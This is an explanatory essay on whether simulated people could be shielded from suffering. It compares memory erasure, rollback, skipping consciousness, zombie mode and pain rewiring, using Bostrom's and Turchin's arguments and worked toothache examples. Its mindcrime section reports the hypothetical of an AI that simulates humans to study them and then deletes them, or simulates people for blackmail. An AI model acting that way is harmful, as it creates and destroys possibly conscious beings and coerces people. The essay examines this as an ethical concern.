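# Shielding simulated people from suffering: memory erasure, interrupted consciousness and rewired pain

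## Simulated people and the objection from their suffering

A simulated person is a human mind running on a computer in enough detail to be conscious, if computation can produce consciousness at all. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and futurists have argued for more than twenty years about what it would mean to build billions of them, and part of that argument concerns pain. The simulator is whoever builds and runs the simulation and can read and edit its contents. A simulated world with people in it would presumably contain toothache, bereavement and war, and the simulator would be responsible for all of it. Some conclude that nobody should create such people. Others reply that a simulator could use *shields*, measures that keep simulated people from suffering while their world goes on. The main proposals are to erase the memory of a bad experience, to switch off consciousness while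 the experience would have occurred, or to alter the mind so that pain no longer hurts.

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* (2021) introduces the idea with a video game character, the American football star Jerry Rice in a game from 1997. The character is a crude figure that runs, catches, drops the ball and takes tackles more or less as the real Rice did. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine the designers improving it until it gives interviews, jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would. By then, Karnofsky thinks, the figure has a mind that works like Rice's. It is software, so its owner can copy it or run it at another speed, and unlike the heroes of *The Matrix*, it needs no body in a tank.

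The analogy overlooks that a game studio could perhaps match everything Rice does without copying anything that happens in his head. Karnofsky himself thinks the likelier route to simulated people is the harder project of scanning a human brain and simulating what the scan finds. He expects neuroscience to be the slow part and thinks computer hardware may already be good enough.

### Whether a simulated person would feel anything

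The best-known discussion of simulated people is *Are you living in a computer simulation?* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). It explicitly assumes, without trying to prove, that consciousness is substrate-independent, meaning that a mind can arise in many different materials, including silicon, if the material has the right structures and processes. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this assumption, in which a program would be conscious if it copied the brain's computational processes in fine detail, for instance down to individual synapses. A program that merely acts human or passes a Turing test might have no experiences.

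The assumption fits best with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, uses pain as an example. For a functionalist, a state is pain because of its typical causes, such as tissue damage, and its typical effects, such as avoidance, protection of the injured part, anger and calls to the doctor. On the rival materialist view, pain is certain neurons firing in a certain way. The simplest version of this view implies that nothing without neurons can feel pain. Functionalists object that an octopus plausibly feels pain even though its nervous system is very unlike a human one.

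Karnofsky gives a more direct argument. Suppose an electronic device replaces one neuron in Karnofsky's brain, taking the same inputs and sending the same outputs. Karnofsky behaves exactly as before, and continues to do so as devices replace the other neurons one at a time. Because making a remark is behaviour, Karnofsky can at no point remark that experience is getting dimmer. If the finished network is then taken out of the skull and fed the same signals directly, the result is a simulated Karnofsky who never noticed any experience fade.

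The weak step is inferring "there was no change" from "would never report a change". Someone who doubts it has in mind a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. If zombies are possible, the rebuilt Karnofsky could be one. Bostrom suggests that a simulator short of computing power might run only a few people in full and make the rest zombies, or "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. But he is unsure how much computing power this would save, and finds it "not even obvious" that anything could behave indistinguishably from a human and lack experience.

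Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block dispute this assumption. A common objection is that a computer model of a hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, so a computer model of a person might not be conscious. Only someone certain that the critics are right can stop worrying about simulated suffering, since there would then be nobody to suffer.

### Ancestor simulations and Bostrom's argument

An ancestor simulation is a simulation of past human history that includes the minds of the people in it. Bostrom thinks one could be feasible because the physical environment would take little computation. The simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone is about to look through a microscope. Nearly all the computation goes into simulating brains. Bostrom assumes 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each,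 30 million seconds in a year and between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second for each brain, and arrives at a total of roughly $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, though the factors actually multiply to about fifteen times that. Bostrom also borrows a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. Using the upper figure for the total, it would simulate all of human mental history in about a millionth of a second, or fifteen millionths with the arithmetic corrected. Bostrom notes that the argument would survive an error of several orders of magnitude, so the correction doesn't affect it.

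One motive for running ancestor simulations is research. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, mentions simulators who want to learn how civilisations develop when nobody is simulating them. Another is entertainment, and Bostrom observes that plenty of people alive now would run ancestor simulations if they had the means. Simulators might also want to bring back the dead. A history accurate enough to contain somebody's grandmother would contain a woman with her memories and habits, though whether she would be the grandmother or a copy is an old dispute about personal identity. How far simulators could shield people from suffering depends on the motive. A game can leave out cholera, but a study of the nineteenth century can't easily do so, and a grandmother who never grieved for anyone may not be the woman her family wanted back.

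Bostrom uses the cheapness of ancestor simulations to argue about our own situation. Call a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that get that far, $f_I$ the fraction of those with the interest and the means to run ancestor simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Each simulated history holds about as many people as a real one, so the head-count cancels, and the fraction of all people with lives like ours who are simulated comes to

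$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product is 100, so 100 out of every 101 people are simulated. Since $N_I$ could be far larger than a million, the fraction stays close to one unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is close to zero. Bostrom therefore concludes that either almost no civilisation reaches the posthuman stage, or almost none that does runs ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Getting from the fraction to the third possibility requires a further principle, that people with no evidence about whether they are simulated should set the probability equal to the fraction of people who are. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief about evenly among the three possibilities, and by 2025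 was giving the idea that we are simulated a "substantial probability" and declining to name a number.

### The objection from suffering

Bostrom speculates that almost no advanced civilisation would run ancestor simulations because they might all come to recognise an ethical prohibition based on the inhabitants' suffering. He gives two replies. First, nobody today can say with confidence that creating a human race would be wrong, and most people think humanity's existence has great ethical value. Second, moral agreement would not be enough, because each civilisation would also need the power to stop every wealthy individual who disagreed.

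Bostrom's reply about the human race casts doubt on the prohibition against running ancestor simulations, but it doesn't show that running one would be permissible. Doubt is enough for his purpose because he is asking whether virtually *every* civilisation would refrain.

The comparison with the human race also breaks down because a simulator can choose a world without burns, while parents who have a child cannot. Bostrom's simulators track the beliefs in every brain, and when somebody notices a glitch, they edit the memory of it or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. If a simulator will do that much to protect the illusion, it is hard to see what excuses doing nothing when a child puts a hand in the fire. The research might need real fires, but the simulator, unlike parents, has to justify allowing them.

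Two decades later Bostrom seems to have moved some way towards this view. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively propose that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, and that we should try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of having been created. They allow that some limited harms might be justified where it would be permissible to treat humans or animals the same way. But they expect such exceptions to be narrower for digital minds, since it may be more practicable to design minds that achieve important goals without suffering. On that reasoning, the objection gets stronger as shields get better, because suffering that a simulator could easily have prevented is harder to defend than suffering it could not have avoided.

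### Mindcrime

Wrongdoing of this sort, against conscious beings that exist only inside a computation, is called *mindcrime*. Before the term existed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He worried that an artificial intelligence built to predict what people do would make increasingly accurate models of them, and that the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person, one that calls itself conscious for much the same reason the original does. If the machine tested a trillion hypotheses about its programmers, it might create a trillion people and delete each one when its hypothesis failed. Yudkowsky wanted a test that could certify a computation as definitely not a person. The test could fail to certify some harmless programs as long as it never certified a real person as a nonperson. He admitted that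 he had no nontrivial test of this kind.

The term "mind crime" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the central example, as summarised in Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an AI simulates humans to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. The post also lists blackmail as a reason an AI might simulate people. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines mind crime as computation that is morally problematic because of its intrinsic properties, whatever its effects on the outside world. *Mindcrime*, an introductory entry on the reference site Arbital, points out that a system could therefore behave impeccably towards everyone outside it while people suffer and die inside it. The entry also records Yudkowsky's alternative name, "mindgenocide", which sounds less Orwellian. Usage has since loosened,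 and Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, describes a writer, Rourke, who applies the term to the abuse and exploitation of digital minds in general.

In most of these cases, a machine creates people by accident. An ancestor simulation creates them deliberately, so the simulator cannot claim not to know they exist, but may not know how they feel. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds may be invisible, running deep inside a processor with no voice or face to arouse sympathy, and that their makers may be able to produce vast numbers of them cheaply. The people in an ancestor simulation would have faces and voices, but only the other inhabitants would see and hear them unless the simulator chose to observe them.

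### Pain, unpleasantness and suffering

"Pain" can mean several things, and a shield that stops one may not stop the others. In an example from Karnofsky, a simulated person puts a hand on a virtual stove. Signals corresponding to a burn reach the simulated brain, which processes them and sends out signals that make the mouth cry "Ow!" and the hand jerk back. This is pain as a *signal*, meaning information about damage together with the reaction to it, and a fairly simple robot could have it. Pain can also mean an unpleasant feeling, and whether the burn *hurts* in this sense is a separate question. Suffering is broader still and covers a person's distress at what is happening to them, including dread before an operation, grief, and the despair of someone whose back has ached for years and who expects no relief.

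Bodily reactions to injury, felt pain and suffering don't always occur together. The body of a patient under general anaesthesia can react to the scalpel though the patient feels nothing. A runner's legs burn in the last mile, but the runner wouldn't call it suffering. A widow can suffer from grief without any physical injury. A functionalist will be wary of separating the pain signal too sharply from the hurt, since on that view any state that plays the full functional role of pain is pain, and removing the hurt must change part of that role. Still, Bostrom and colleagues think it possible that some treatment that would wrong an animal would be unobjectionable for a digital mind built to interpret the stimulus differently. They add that humanlike digital minds may have interests besides freedom from suffering, such as survival, dignity, knowledge and autonomy. Shielding these minds from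 pain would not obviously protect those other interests.

A simulator could shield the person with the burnt hand in three ways. It could let the burn hurt and afterwards delete the memory. It could leave out the painful minute and supply a false memory of it, which Bostrom mentions in passing as a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil. Or it could rebuild the person so that the signal arrives and the hand jerks back but nothing hurts. A week later, people shielded in any of these ways may truthfully say that they aren't suffering from the burn, although the first was in agony at the time. Outside observers would have to rely mostly on what these people say, which raises the question of whether a shield removes the objection to creating simulated people or only the evidence for it.

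## How each kind of shield would work

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, simulators hide glitches by editing brains or rerunning part of the simulation. The same methods would also work on pain. A simulator could presumably delete the memory of a kidney stone, or rerun a scene to remove a car crash.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom suggests that simulators might spare people suffering by leaving out parts of their mental lives and supplying false memories of what they would typically have experienced in the gap. Someone who remembers a miserable winter may never have lived through it. Bostrom applies this idea to the problem of evil, the question of why a good creator would permit suffering. Perhaps there is no suffering, and "all memories of suffering are illusions". He adds that people can take this hypothesis seriously only while they aren't suffering. Someone with a migraine has direct evidence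 against it, but the memory of a past migraine could be one the simulators supplied.

These false memories only have to be typical, as long as they don't strike the person as odd. The simulator needn't work out what that particular person would have gone through that winter. That might be good enough for a game, but a simulator who wants to bring back an actual dead person has a harder job, because the missing winter should have the same lasting effects on the person as the real one did.

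### A simulation for bringing back the dead

In *You Only Live Twice*, the Russian researcher Alexey Turchin proposes using an ancestor simulation to resurrect everyone who has ever lived. He assumes that a sufficiently accurate copy of a dead person would be that person. A future superintelligent AI would carry out the resurrection in six steps.

1. The AI collects all the surviving evidence about the past, including writing, video, DNA, archaeological finds and any brain scans. The record might begin with the invention of writing, around 3000 BC, or only in the twentieth century, when there is plenty of data about individuals.
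2. The AI simulates human history from known initial conditions and steers it towards known events, so that Homer does write the *Iliad*. People who left almost no trace become non-player characters, like the extras in a video game, or the AI generates them at random.
3. Whenever someone in the simulation dies, the AI records the state of that person's mind.
4. The AI skips moments of unbearable suffering and outputs only their results.
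5. When the simulation ends, the AI has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. The AI moves these people into a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first match their religious expectations, and there it gradually teaches them what has happened and how to live in their new world.

Skipping is a rule that applies throughout the simulated history rather than a separate stage. When suffering passes a certain level, the AI stops computing it, works out how it would have affected the person, and continues from there. In *You only live twice*, a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Turchin (2019) describes this as turning off experience when pain is too strong and calculating the choices people made because of it.

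Turchin suggests that the threshold could be high. His example of unbearable suffering is dying in flames, and he points out that most people never feel anything so bad, so skipping it wouldn't affect who they are. But a threshold that high would let through most of what people ordinarily complain about, presumably including toothache and many broken bones. A lower threshold would spare people more suffering, though Turchin accepts that it would make the copies less faithful.

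Turchin also allows for a physical version of the project, in which people with biological brains live on something like the set of *The Truman Show* while tiny robots regulate them. The AI couldn't protect these people by leaving a stretch of time uncomputed, because their brains would keep working on their own, so it would need something closer to an anaesthetic.

### The night of toothache

Turchin illustrates skipping with a much milder case than burning to death. A man has a toothache all night and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. No historical record shows what he decided. The AI can simulate the whole night and easily predict his decision, but then he has to suffer through the pain, or it can skip the night and choose for him at random.

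The random choice may well differ from the one the original man made. Turchin's answer relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the AI uses a quantum random number, the simulated man buys the implant in some branches and keeps his money in others. Turchin also supposes that the original man bought it in some branches and not in others, and that simulators in all of them follow the same policy. If the simulator in one branch gets the original man's choice wrong, a simulator in another branch should then get it right.

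This works only if the simulator uses the right odds. Suppose the original man paid in a fraction $p$ of the branches, and every simulator makes him pay with probability $q$. A fraction $q$ of the simulated men then pay, which matches the originals only if $q = p$. In Turchin's example, a dead friend's surname was Smith in one universe and Simpson in another, so a fair coin gives the right proportions. But if the man with toothache paid in nine branches out of ten, a fair coin would make too few of the simulated men pay. The simulator therefore needs to know roughly how a night of toothache affects what people are willing to spend, even if it chooses at random.

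If the threshold were suffering as severe as burning to death, the AI would have simulated the toothache in full. A simulator willing to give up more accuracy to prevent more suffering could also use the random choice.

### Zombies above a pain threshold

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a benevolent AI might simulate the past if it turned people into philosophical zombies whenever their pain passed a certain threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. Afterwards, these people could still have false memories of the pain. The paper offers this idea in reply to the objection that a benevolent AI would never simulate the past because of the suffering in it.

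"Turning off experience" could mean either skipping a period or making someone a zombie, who behaves normally but experiences nothing. If a simulator skips a man's night of toothache, it computes nothing in his mind between bedtime and morning. If it makes him a zombie for the night, he still gets out of bed, paces around, curses the dentist and wakes his wife, and the computer has to produce all of that behaviour.

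How much computing this takes depends on the kind of zombie. Turchin and colleagues mention non-player characters, which produce only simple preprogrammed behaviour, and "full-blown" zombies. A preprogrammed routine of tossing and groaning might be enough if the man is alone in a dark bedroom. But if he spends two hours on the phone to his sister, she would soon notice such a routine, so the simulator would need a full-blown zombie. Turchin and colleagues set aside the question of whether full-blown zombies are possible.

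Zombies could also replace a person for life. Turchin suggests this for people who have said they don't want to be simulated. Non-player characters would take their place whenever they appeared in other people's lives. In zombie mode, by contrast, the man with the toothache lacks consciousness only from eleven at night until the next morning.

### Erasing, rolling back, skipping and zombie mode

Suppose the toothache begins at eleven at night, peaks at three, and fades by seven. The man decides about the implant over breakfast.

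With **memory erasure**, the simulator runs the whole night, the man feels all of it, and the simulator then deletes the record. If it deletes the memory before breakfast, the man won't know how much his bad tooth can hurt, and he may well keep his money. If it waits until after breakfast, he makes the same decision he would have made anyway, but is left with a large bill he can't explain. The simulator could avoid this by letting him remember that he had terrible toothache on Tuesday, but not how it felt. It also has to deal with evidence outside his head, such as the empty packet of painkillers and his wife's memory of the groaning.

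A cruder method is to replace the whole mind with an earlier copy. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg imagines an emulation (a software model of a scanned brain) that takes a fatal risk and is restored from a backup, without any memories formed since the backup was made. The article also raises the question of whether an emulation could volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments if researchers agreed to delete the suffering copy and restore the backup. If the simulator restored the man's mind from a copy made at ten in the evening, he would lose the toothache along with everything else he had experienced since then. Yegor Tkachenko has proposed enforced amnesia for AI systems that might be suffering unnoticed.

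**Rollback** restores the world as well as the mind. At three in the morning the simulator stops everything, reloads the state it saved at ten, changes something and runs the night again. The change is needed because a deterministic program that starts from the same state with the same inputs will produce the same toothache. The simulator might stop a crack in the tooth just short of the nerve. The man then sleeps well, his wife has nothing to forget, and nobody mentions an implant. If the historical record shows that he bought one, the simulator has to make that happen some other way.

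The man in the discarded run has still had four hours of toothache. The simulator could reduce this to a few seconds by stopping as soon as the pain starts, which would be closer to the brief rewinding that Bostrom describes. But in a world of billions, somebody's tooth is always starting to hurt, and a simulator that reloaded the whole world each time would make almost no progress. It would have to reload a smaller part of the world, such as the man's bedroom, and then reconcile the new version of the night with what had happened outside. If he had phoned his sister at two, the simulator would have to deal with her memory of the call.

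With **skipping**, the simulator stops computing the man's mind at eleven and restarts it at seven in a state it has constructed. He is tired, his jaw is sore and he remembers a dreadful night. He then decides about the implant based on that memory, unless the simulator chooses for him, as in Turchin's example. Skipping is easiest when he is alone. If his wife is lying next to him, she will notice that he doesn't move or answer, so the simulator must skip her night too, edit her memories, or find some other way to move his body.

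The simulator also needs a source for the memories. It could run the night to find out what the man would remember, but then he would suffer after all. Turchin and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a simulation that began only yesterday, with everybody's memories already in place. It seems that someone would have had to run an earlier simulation to make those memories consistent. They reply that a simulator could prepare a set of memories once and use it for many short runs, as in the television series *Westworld*, where characters start each day with the same old memories. One person's night of toothache might likewise provide memories for millions of others, with the details changed, so that only one person suffered. That might be enough if the simulator needed only typical memories. To find out how the night would have affected this particular man, it would have to calculate the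 effects without running his mind through the night.

In **zombie mode**, the computer produces the man's behaviour all night but, if the method works, he experiences nothing. At three he tells his wife that he can't bear the pain any longer. At seven his experience resumes, with false memories of the pain. The simulator doesn't need to correct his wife's memories or refill the packet of painkillers, because he behaved just as he would have without a shield. If he gives in at four and orders the implant online, he commits himself to a large expense while experiencing nothing.

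A pain threshold complicates both skipping and zombie mode. Suppose the man's pain rises from zero to eight on a ten-point scale, and the threshold is six. He feels it climb to six, feels nothing while it is higher, and then feels it subside from six. The simulator has to join the two conscious stretches so that he doesn't notice the gap. If he is to know how bad the tooth became, it also has to give him a memory of the worst part. In zombie mode, the simulator can keep tracking the signals from the tooth to tell when to switch experience back on. If it skips the interval entirely, it has to estimate when the pain would have fallen back to six. It could also keep simulating the tooth but not the man's mind.

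### Changing how pain feels

Hedonic rewiring changes what the man feels during the night. His mind still runs without a break from eleven to seven, and he can remember the night accurately the next day. The simulator can change the incoming signal, how unpleasant he finds it, or his general mood.

In Live Science, Sandberg proposes such measures for emulated animals. Since nobody could easily prove whether software suffers, he would assume that emulated animals can feel as much as real ones, and either give them virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. For the man with toothache, a virtual painkiller could block the signal from the tooth to the brain, as a dentist's injection does, and it could last for one night. If the simulator left out the pain system, he would never have had toothache, and he might discover the bad tooth only when it broke. The simulator could also turn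 the signal down, so that pain of strength eight arrived as pain of strength two, or replace it with a harmless signal, such as a persistent metallic taste that meant he needed a dentist.

The simulator could instead leave the signal alone and remove its *unpleasantness*. The man would know which tooth was affected, that the pain was throbbing, and that it was stronger than an hour ago, but it wouldn't bother him. The simulator would have to identify whatever makes the sensation unpleasant and disable only that. The man might still pay for the implant for other reasons, such as wanting to chew properly, but he wouldn't pay to avoid another night like the last.

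A change in general *mood* would affect much more than toothache. Suppose a person's feelings are rated from −10 (bad) to 10 (good), with an ordinary night at 2 and the night of toothache at −6. If the simulator adds 7 to every rating and extends the top of the scale, the ordinary night becomes 9 and the toothache 1. The toothache is still eight points worse than an ordinary night, so the man may be as keen as ever to get rid of it, although his rating stays above zero.

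If the simulator instead compresses the bad half of the scale by dividing every negative value by six, the toothache moves from −6 to −1 and the ordinary night stays at 2. The man still prefers the ordinary night, but the gap has shrunk from eight points to three, so he might put off seeing the dentist. The philosopher David Pearce wants to replace suffering with differing degrees of well-being, which resembles shifting the whole scale upwards. Agarwal and Edelman have looked for ways to build conscious AI that could function without suffering.

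### The toothache under each design

The designs differ in how much the simulator must predict. With memory erasure, it can wait until morning to see what happened before deciding what to delete. If it skips the night instead, it must predict at eleven what the man will be like at seven. Any simulator that uses a pain threshold must also be able to tell from the simulated brain's state how much the person is hurting or is about to hurt.

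The table assumes that the simulator erases the memory before breakfast and that, in zombie mode, the man doesn't decide until he is conscious again. "Beforehand" means before the simulator carries out the operation.

| Design | What the computer runs | What the man feels that night | What he remembers | What he does about the implant | What the simulator must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
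| No shield | The whole night | All the pain | The pain he felt | Decides with the pain in mind | Nothing about pain in particular |
| Memory erasure | The whole night, followed by a deletion | All the pain | Nothing, or only the fact that he had toothache | Decides without remembering how it felt | Where his brain holds the memory, and what other traces the night left |
| Rollback | The night until the simulator stops it, then an altered version | Pain in the discarded run and none in the new one | Only the new version | Has no decision to make, unless the simulator arranges one | Which saved state to restore, and what change will prevent the toothache |
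| Skipping | None of his mind from eleven to seven | Nothing | A constructed memory of a bad night | Decides from that memory, or the simulator chooses for him | When the pain would start and end, and how it would have affected him |
| Zombie mode | His behaviour all night, without experience | Nothing, if the method works | A false memory of the pain | Decides from the false memory | How to produce his behaviour without experience, and what memory to give him |
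| Rewiring the signal | The whole night, with the signal weakened, blocked or replaced | Less pain, no pain or a substitute sensation | What he felt | May do nothing unless something else alerts him to the bad tooth | Which pathways carry the signal |
| Rewiring unpleasantness | The whole night, with the signal intact | Pain that doesn't bother him | Pain that didn't bother him | Decides for reasons other than relief | What makes the sensation unpleasant |
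| Rewiring mood | The whole night, with his mood raised or its low end compressed | A worse night than usual, but better than it would have been | What he felt | May be as keen to pay as before, or less keen if the gap has shrunk | How his brain sets his mood, and how mood affects his choices |

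## The case that shielding makes a simulation acceptable

Alexey Turchin, whose plan for resurrecting the dead has an AI skip moments of unbearable pain, thinks human life is good overall and another century of it would be good. He rejects negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, but he opposes repeating *intense* suffering. Once a simulator blocks that, the simulated people have ordinary lives with ordinary troubles. Most people with such lives are glad to have them, so a benevolent simulator would be free to simulate the past.

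*Replication Ethics* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which the only reason to create anyone is the value of a typical life. The simulated people live on a sealed computer that no outsider observes, so their lives can't serve as research or entertainment. Since a solitary life might be miserable, each person gets a world that seems full of other people. The paper suggests that making those other people convincing might require simulating them too. If so, a simulator couldn't create one protected person without creating many others who also needed protection.

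Turchin credits Jacob Cannell with outlining the idea of resurrection by simulation in 2012. In *Resurrection through simulation*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Cannell argues that human life is worth having despite its pains. He observes that people suffer a great deal, yet very few would rather not exist. He also says that evolution culls "existential pessimists". This weakens his argument, because if natural selection would have made people want to live whether or not their lives were good, their wanting to live is poor evidence that their lives are good. Still, a simulator would need a strong reason to overrule what most people think of their own lives.

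Turchin's practical reason for blocking only the worst pain is that skipping parts of a life makes the copy less accurate. An AI that could work out the effects of every night and day without running them would avoid this problem, but Turchin accepts that it would then have no need to simulate humanity at all. Without such an AI, anyone who wants an exact immortal copy must go through all the suffering of their life again. Turchin calls the willingness to do so *amor fati*, love of one's fate, and doubts that everyone would share it, even if paradise followed.

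He also informally surveyed his social network, and 70% said they would want to create a simulation with sentient beings in it. He then ran a Twitter poll on who should live in a simulation the respondent completely owned. With six days of voting left, two people had chosen conscious beings, eight had chosen conscious beings without suffering, one had chosen not to create a simulation, and nobody had chosen only non-player characters.

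Eight out of eleven is 73%, but even if the poll had sampled humanity at random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 90%, and it sampled only a futurist's Twitter followers. The winning option also described suffering as "blocked after some level", which would have attracted both people who wanted a painless world and people content to block only the worst agonies. At most, the poll suggests that people who like the idea of owning a simulation would rather have some shield than none, but it can't show that a shield makes the simulation permissible.

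### How much suffering a threshold removes

Suppose a life contains 20,000 hours of pain at level 3 on a ten-point scale, 1,000 hours at level 6 and 10 hours at level 9. Level 3 might be a sore back, level 6 a broken arm and level 9 a severe burn. A shield that acts above level 8 removes only the ten worst hours. If the badness of an hour is proportional to its level, the share of the total that it removes is

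$$\frac{10 \times 9}{20{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 6 + 10 \times 9} = \frac{90}{66{,}090} \approx 0.14\%$$

On this reckoning the shield is almost useless. But the reckoning also implies that an hour of severe burns is only as bad as three hours of backache, which hardly anyone who has had both would believe. Suppose instead that an hour counts 1 at level 3, 100 at level 6 and 10,000 at level 9. The share becomes

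$$\frac{10 \times 10{,}000}{20{,}000 \times 1 + 1{,}000 \times 100 + 10 \times 10{,}000} = \frac{100{,}000}{220{,}000} \approx 45\%$$

The table adds two other weightings and a lower threshold.

| Badness of an hour at levels 3, 6 and 9 | Share removed by a shield above 8 | Share removed by a shield above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 and 9 | 0.14% | 9.2% |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 3.2% | 35% |
| 1, 100 and 10,000 | 45% | 91% |
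| 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 91% | 99.8% |

A threshold of 8 therefore prevents most of the suffering in this life only if badness rises extremely steeply. Even if a burn is ten thousand times as bad as a backache, the thousand hours at level 6 are together exactly as bad as the ten hours at level 9, and the shield prevents none of the hours at level 6.

Lowering the threshold takes away more of the person's life, at least if the simulator works by switching off consciousness. With a threshold of 5, this person loses 1,010 hours, or about nine weeks of waking life. With a threshold of 2, he loses 21,010 hours, or more than three and a half years. Someone with a sore back still sees friends and reads novels, and switching off his consciousness to spare him the backache would take those away too. A virtual painkiller would be better for the backache, if it worked. The threshold for skipping should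 be the point where the pain in an hour becomes worse than losing the hour. For most people, that point is probably well below the pain of burning to death.

But these figures describe a fairly lucky life. Someone dying slowly of cancer might spend 1,000 hours at level 9 rather than ten. The same shield, blocking everything above level 8, would then remove 12% of the badness if the levels are weighted proportionally and almost 99% if they are weighted 1, 100 and 10,000. A high threshold does little for most people but helps those with the worst lives a great deal, which is a point in Turchin's favour.

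In *Back to the Future*, Turchin assumes that pain below an "unbearable" level is normal and can be ignored. In effect he gives it no weight, so a shield that blocks only unbearable pain removes all the pain that counts. He defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would make suicide a rational choice. One night of toothache doesn't qualify, but cancer may. The same agony may be bearable for two seconds but not for an hour.

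Defining unbearable suffering as suffering that makes suicide rational doesn't fit a shield that responds only to the intensity of pain at each moment. Months of pain at level 6, with no hope of relief, might make suicide rational, but a shield set at level 8 would never switch on. The simulator would also have to track how long the pain had lasted and whether the sufferer expected it to end. It is also unclear why bearable suffering should count for nothing, since people can bear a broken arm and still want an anaesthetic. Turchin thinks people overestimate how bad milder suffering is, but allows that this may vary from person to person.

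### Compensation in an afterlife

Supporters of resurrection also justify the pain that shielding doesn't prevent. They argue that when the simulated life ends, the person moves into an afterlife so long and happy that it outweighs any earlier suffering. Cannell argues that a relatively small, finite amount of suffering may matter little compared with tremendous joy, and speculates that it might even increase the joy by contrast. Turchin has spoken of a hundred years of bliss for every moment of pain.

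If a life contains suffering of total badness $S$, and each year of the afterlife adds happiness worth $b$, the happiness outweighs the suffering after $S/b$ years. An endless afterlife will therefore outweigh any finite suffering. This should make us suspicious of the argument, because it would also excuse a simulator who used no shield at all, or who added tortures that weren't in the historical record. Cannell's essay proposes no shield. Compensation can justify the pain only if the simulator can't provide the afterlife without it. A surgeon may hurt a patient to save her life, but a surgeon who leaves out the anaesthetic for no reason can't excuse it by pointing to the forty good years that follow.

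Cannell thinks the suffering is necessary. When a reader suggested sparing the resurrected people their traumas, he answered that each person's history is bound up with everyone else's. Changing much of that history would produce largely different people, so the repairs would have to wait until after each person's death. On Turchin's model, too, nobody can come back without first reliving their life. But he admits this may be false, since current language models can create good models of past people without simulating their lives. His paper on resurrection describes a similar method, in which an AI adjusts a general model of a human mind until it matches the records of a particular person. He expects the result to be rough, rather like a very advanced chatbot. Whether the suffering is necessary therefore depends on how close a copy has to be, since the afterlife can begin at once if a rough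 likeness is enough.

Compensation has an advantage over most arguments that weigh suffering against happiness, because the happiness goes to the person who suffered rather than to someone else. This holds only if the person in the afterlife really is the same person. The defence is also available only to simulators who provide an afterlife. It doesn't cover a historian who simulates the fourteenth century and switches the simulation off when the paper is finished.

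Turchin also mentions that the AI might compute history backwards, from known outcomes to their causes. Some supporters of resurrection see a moral advantage in this, because the simulator would recover each person as they were at the very end of life, after the suffering had already happened. These people would probably not object to having their pasts simulated if that brought back others they had loved.

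Yet the simulator still has to work back through those pasts. If computing a brain state is enough to produce the matching experience, the man with the toothache still suffers it, even though the computer produces the next morning's breakfast first. He would notice no difference, because at each moment he would remember the earlier parts of the night as usual. Running history backwards would spare him only if experience requires earlier brain states to cause later ones, and nobody knows whether it does.

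A bolder defence is that the suffering has already happened, so simulating it again adds nothing. One reader of Cannell's essay argued that the number of exact copies of a mind has no moral significance as long as there is at least one. On this view, a few hundred exact copies of the reader's present happiness would not make the world significantly better, and exact copies of past misery would not make it worse. A simulator could also add a peaceful ending. Another reader pointed out that Nick Bostrom disagrees with this view of copies.

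Even if the principle is right, it excuses only a simulator who reproduces the past exactly. Some of the random choices Turchin's AI makes would cause suffering that no historical person experienced. The principle also implies that a second copy of a good life would have no value, which is awkward for anyone who wants to create good lives by copying them.

### Curing suffering with copies

A simulator can shield only the people it simulates. Turchin and colleagues point out that if benevolent AIs refused to simulate the past, a larger share of simulations would have cruel or indifferent makers. That alone is no reason to run another benevolent simulation, since it wouldn't help the people in the cruel ones. But Turchin also proposes a way to help them, along with people whose suffering is already over. He recalls hearing screams one night from a burning flat where a young girl died behind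 barred windows, and asks what anyone could do about such pain now.

Turchin's answer in *Back to the Future* is to make copies. Suppose a woman is in agony at time $t$. A benevolent AI somewhere else creates 1,000 copies of her mind as it would be a moment later, at $t+1$, except that the pain has stopped. Every copy remembers the agony and goes on to a happy life, while her original mind continues in pain. There are now 1,001 minds that remember being her at time $t$, and she can't tell in advance which one she will turn out to be. Turchin uses the self-sampling assumption, which says she should reason as if she were picked at random from these minds. Her probability of relief is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

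The AI repeats this for each later moment at which the original is still suffering. If it makes $k$ copies each time, the probability that she is still in the original sequence after $n$ steps is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k+1}\right)^n$$

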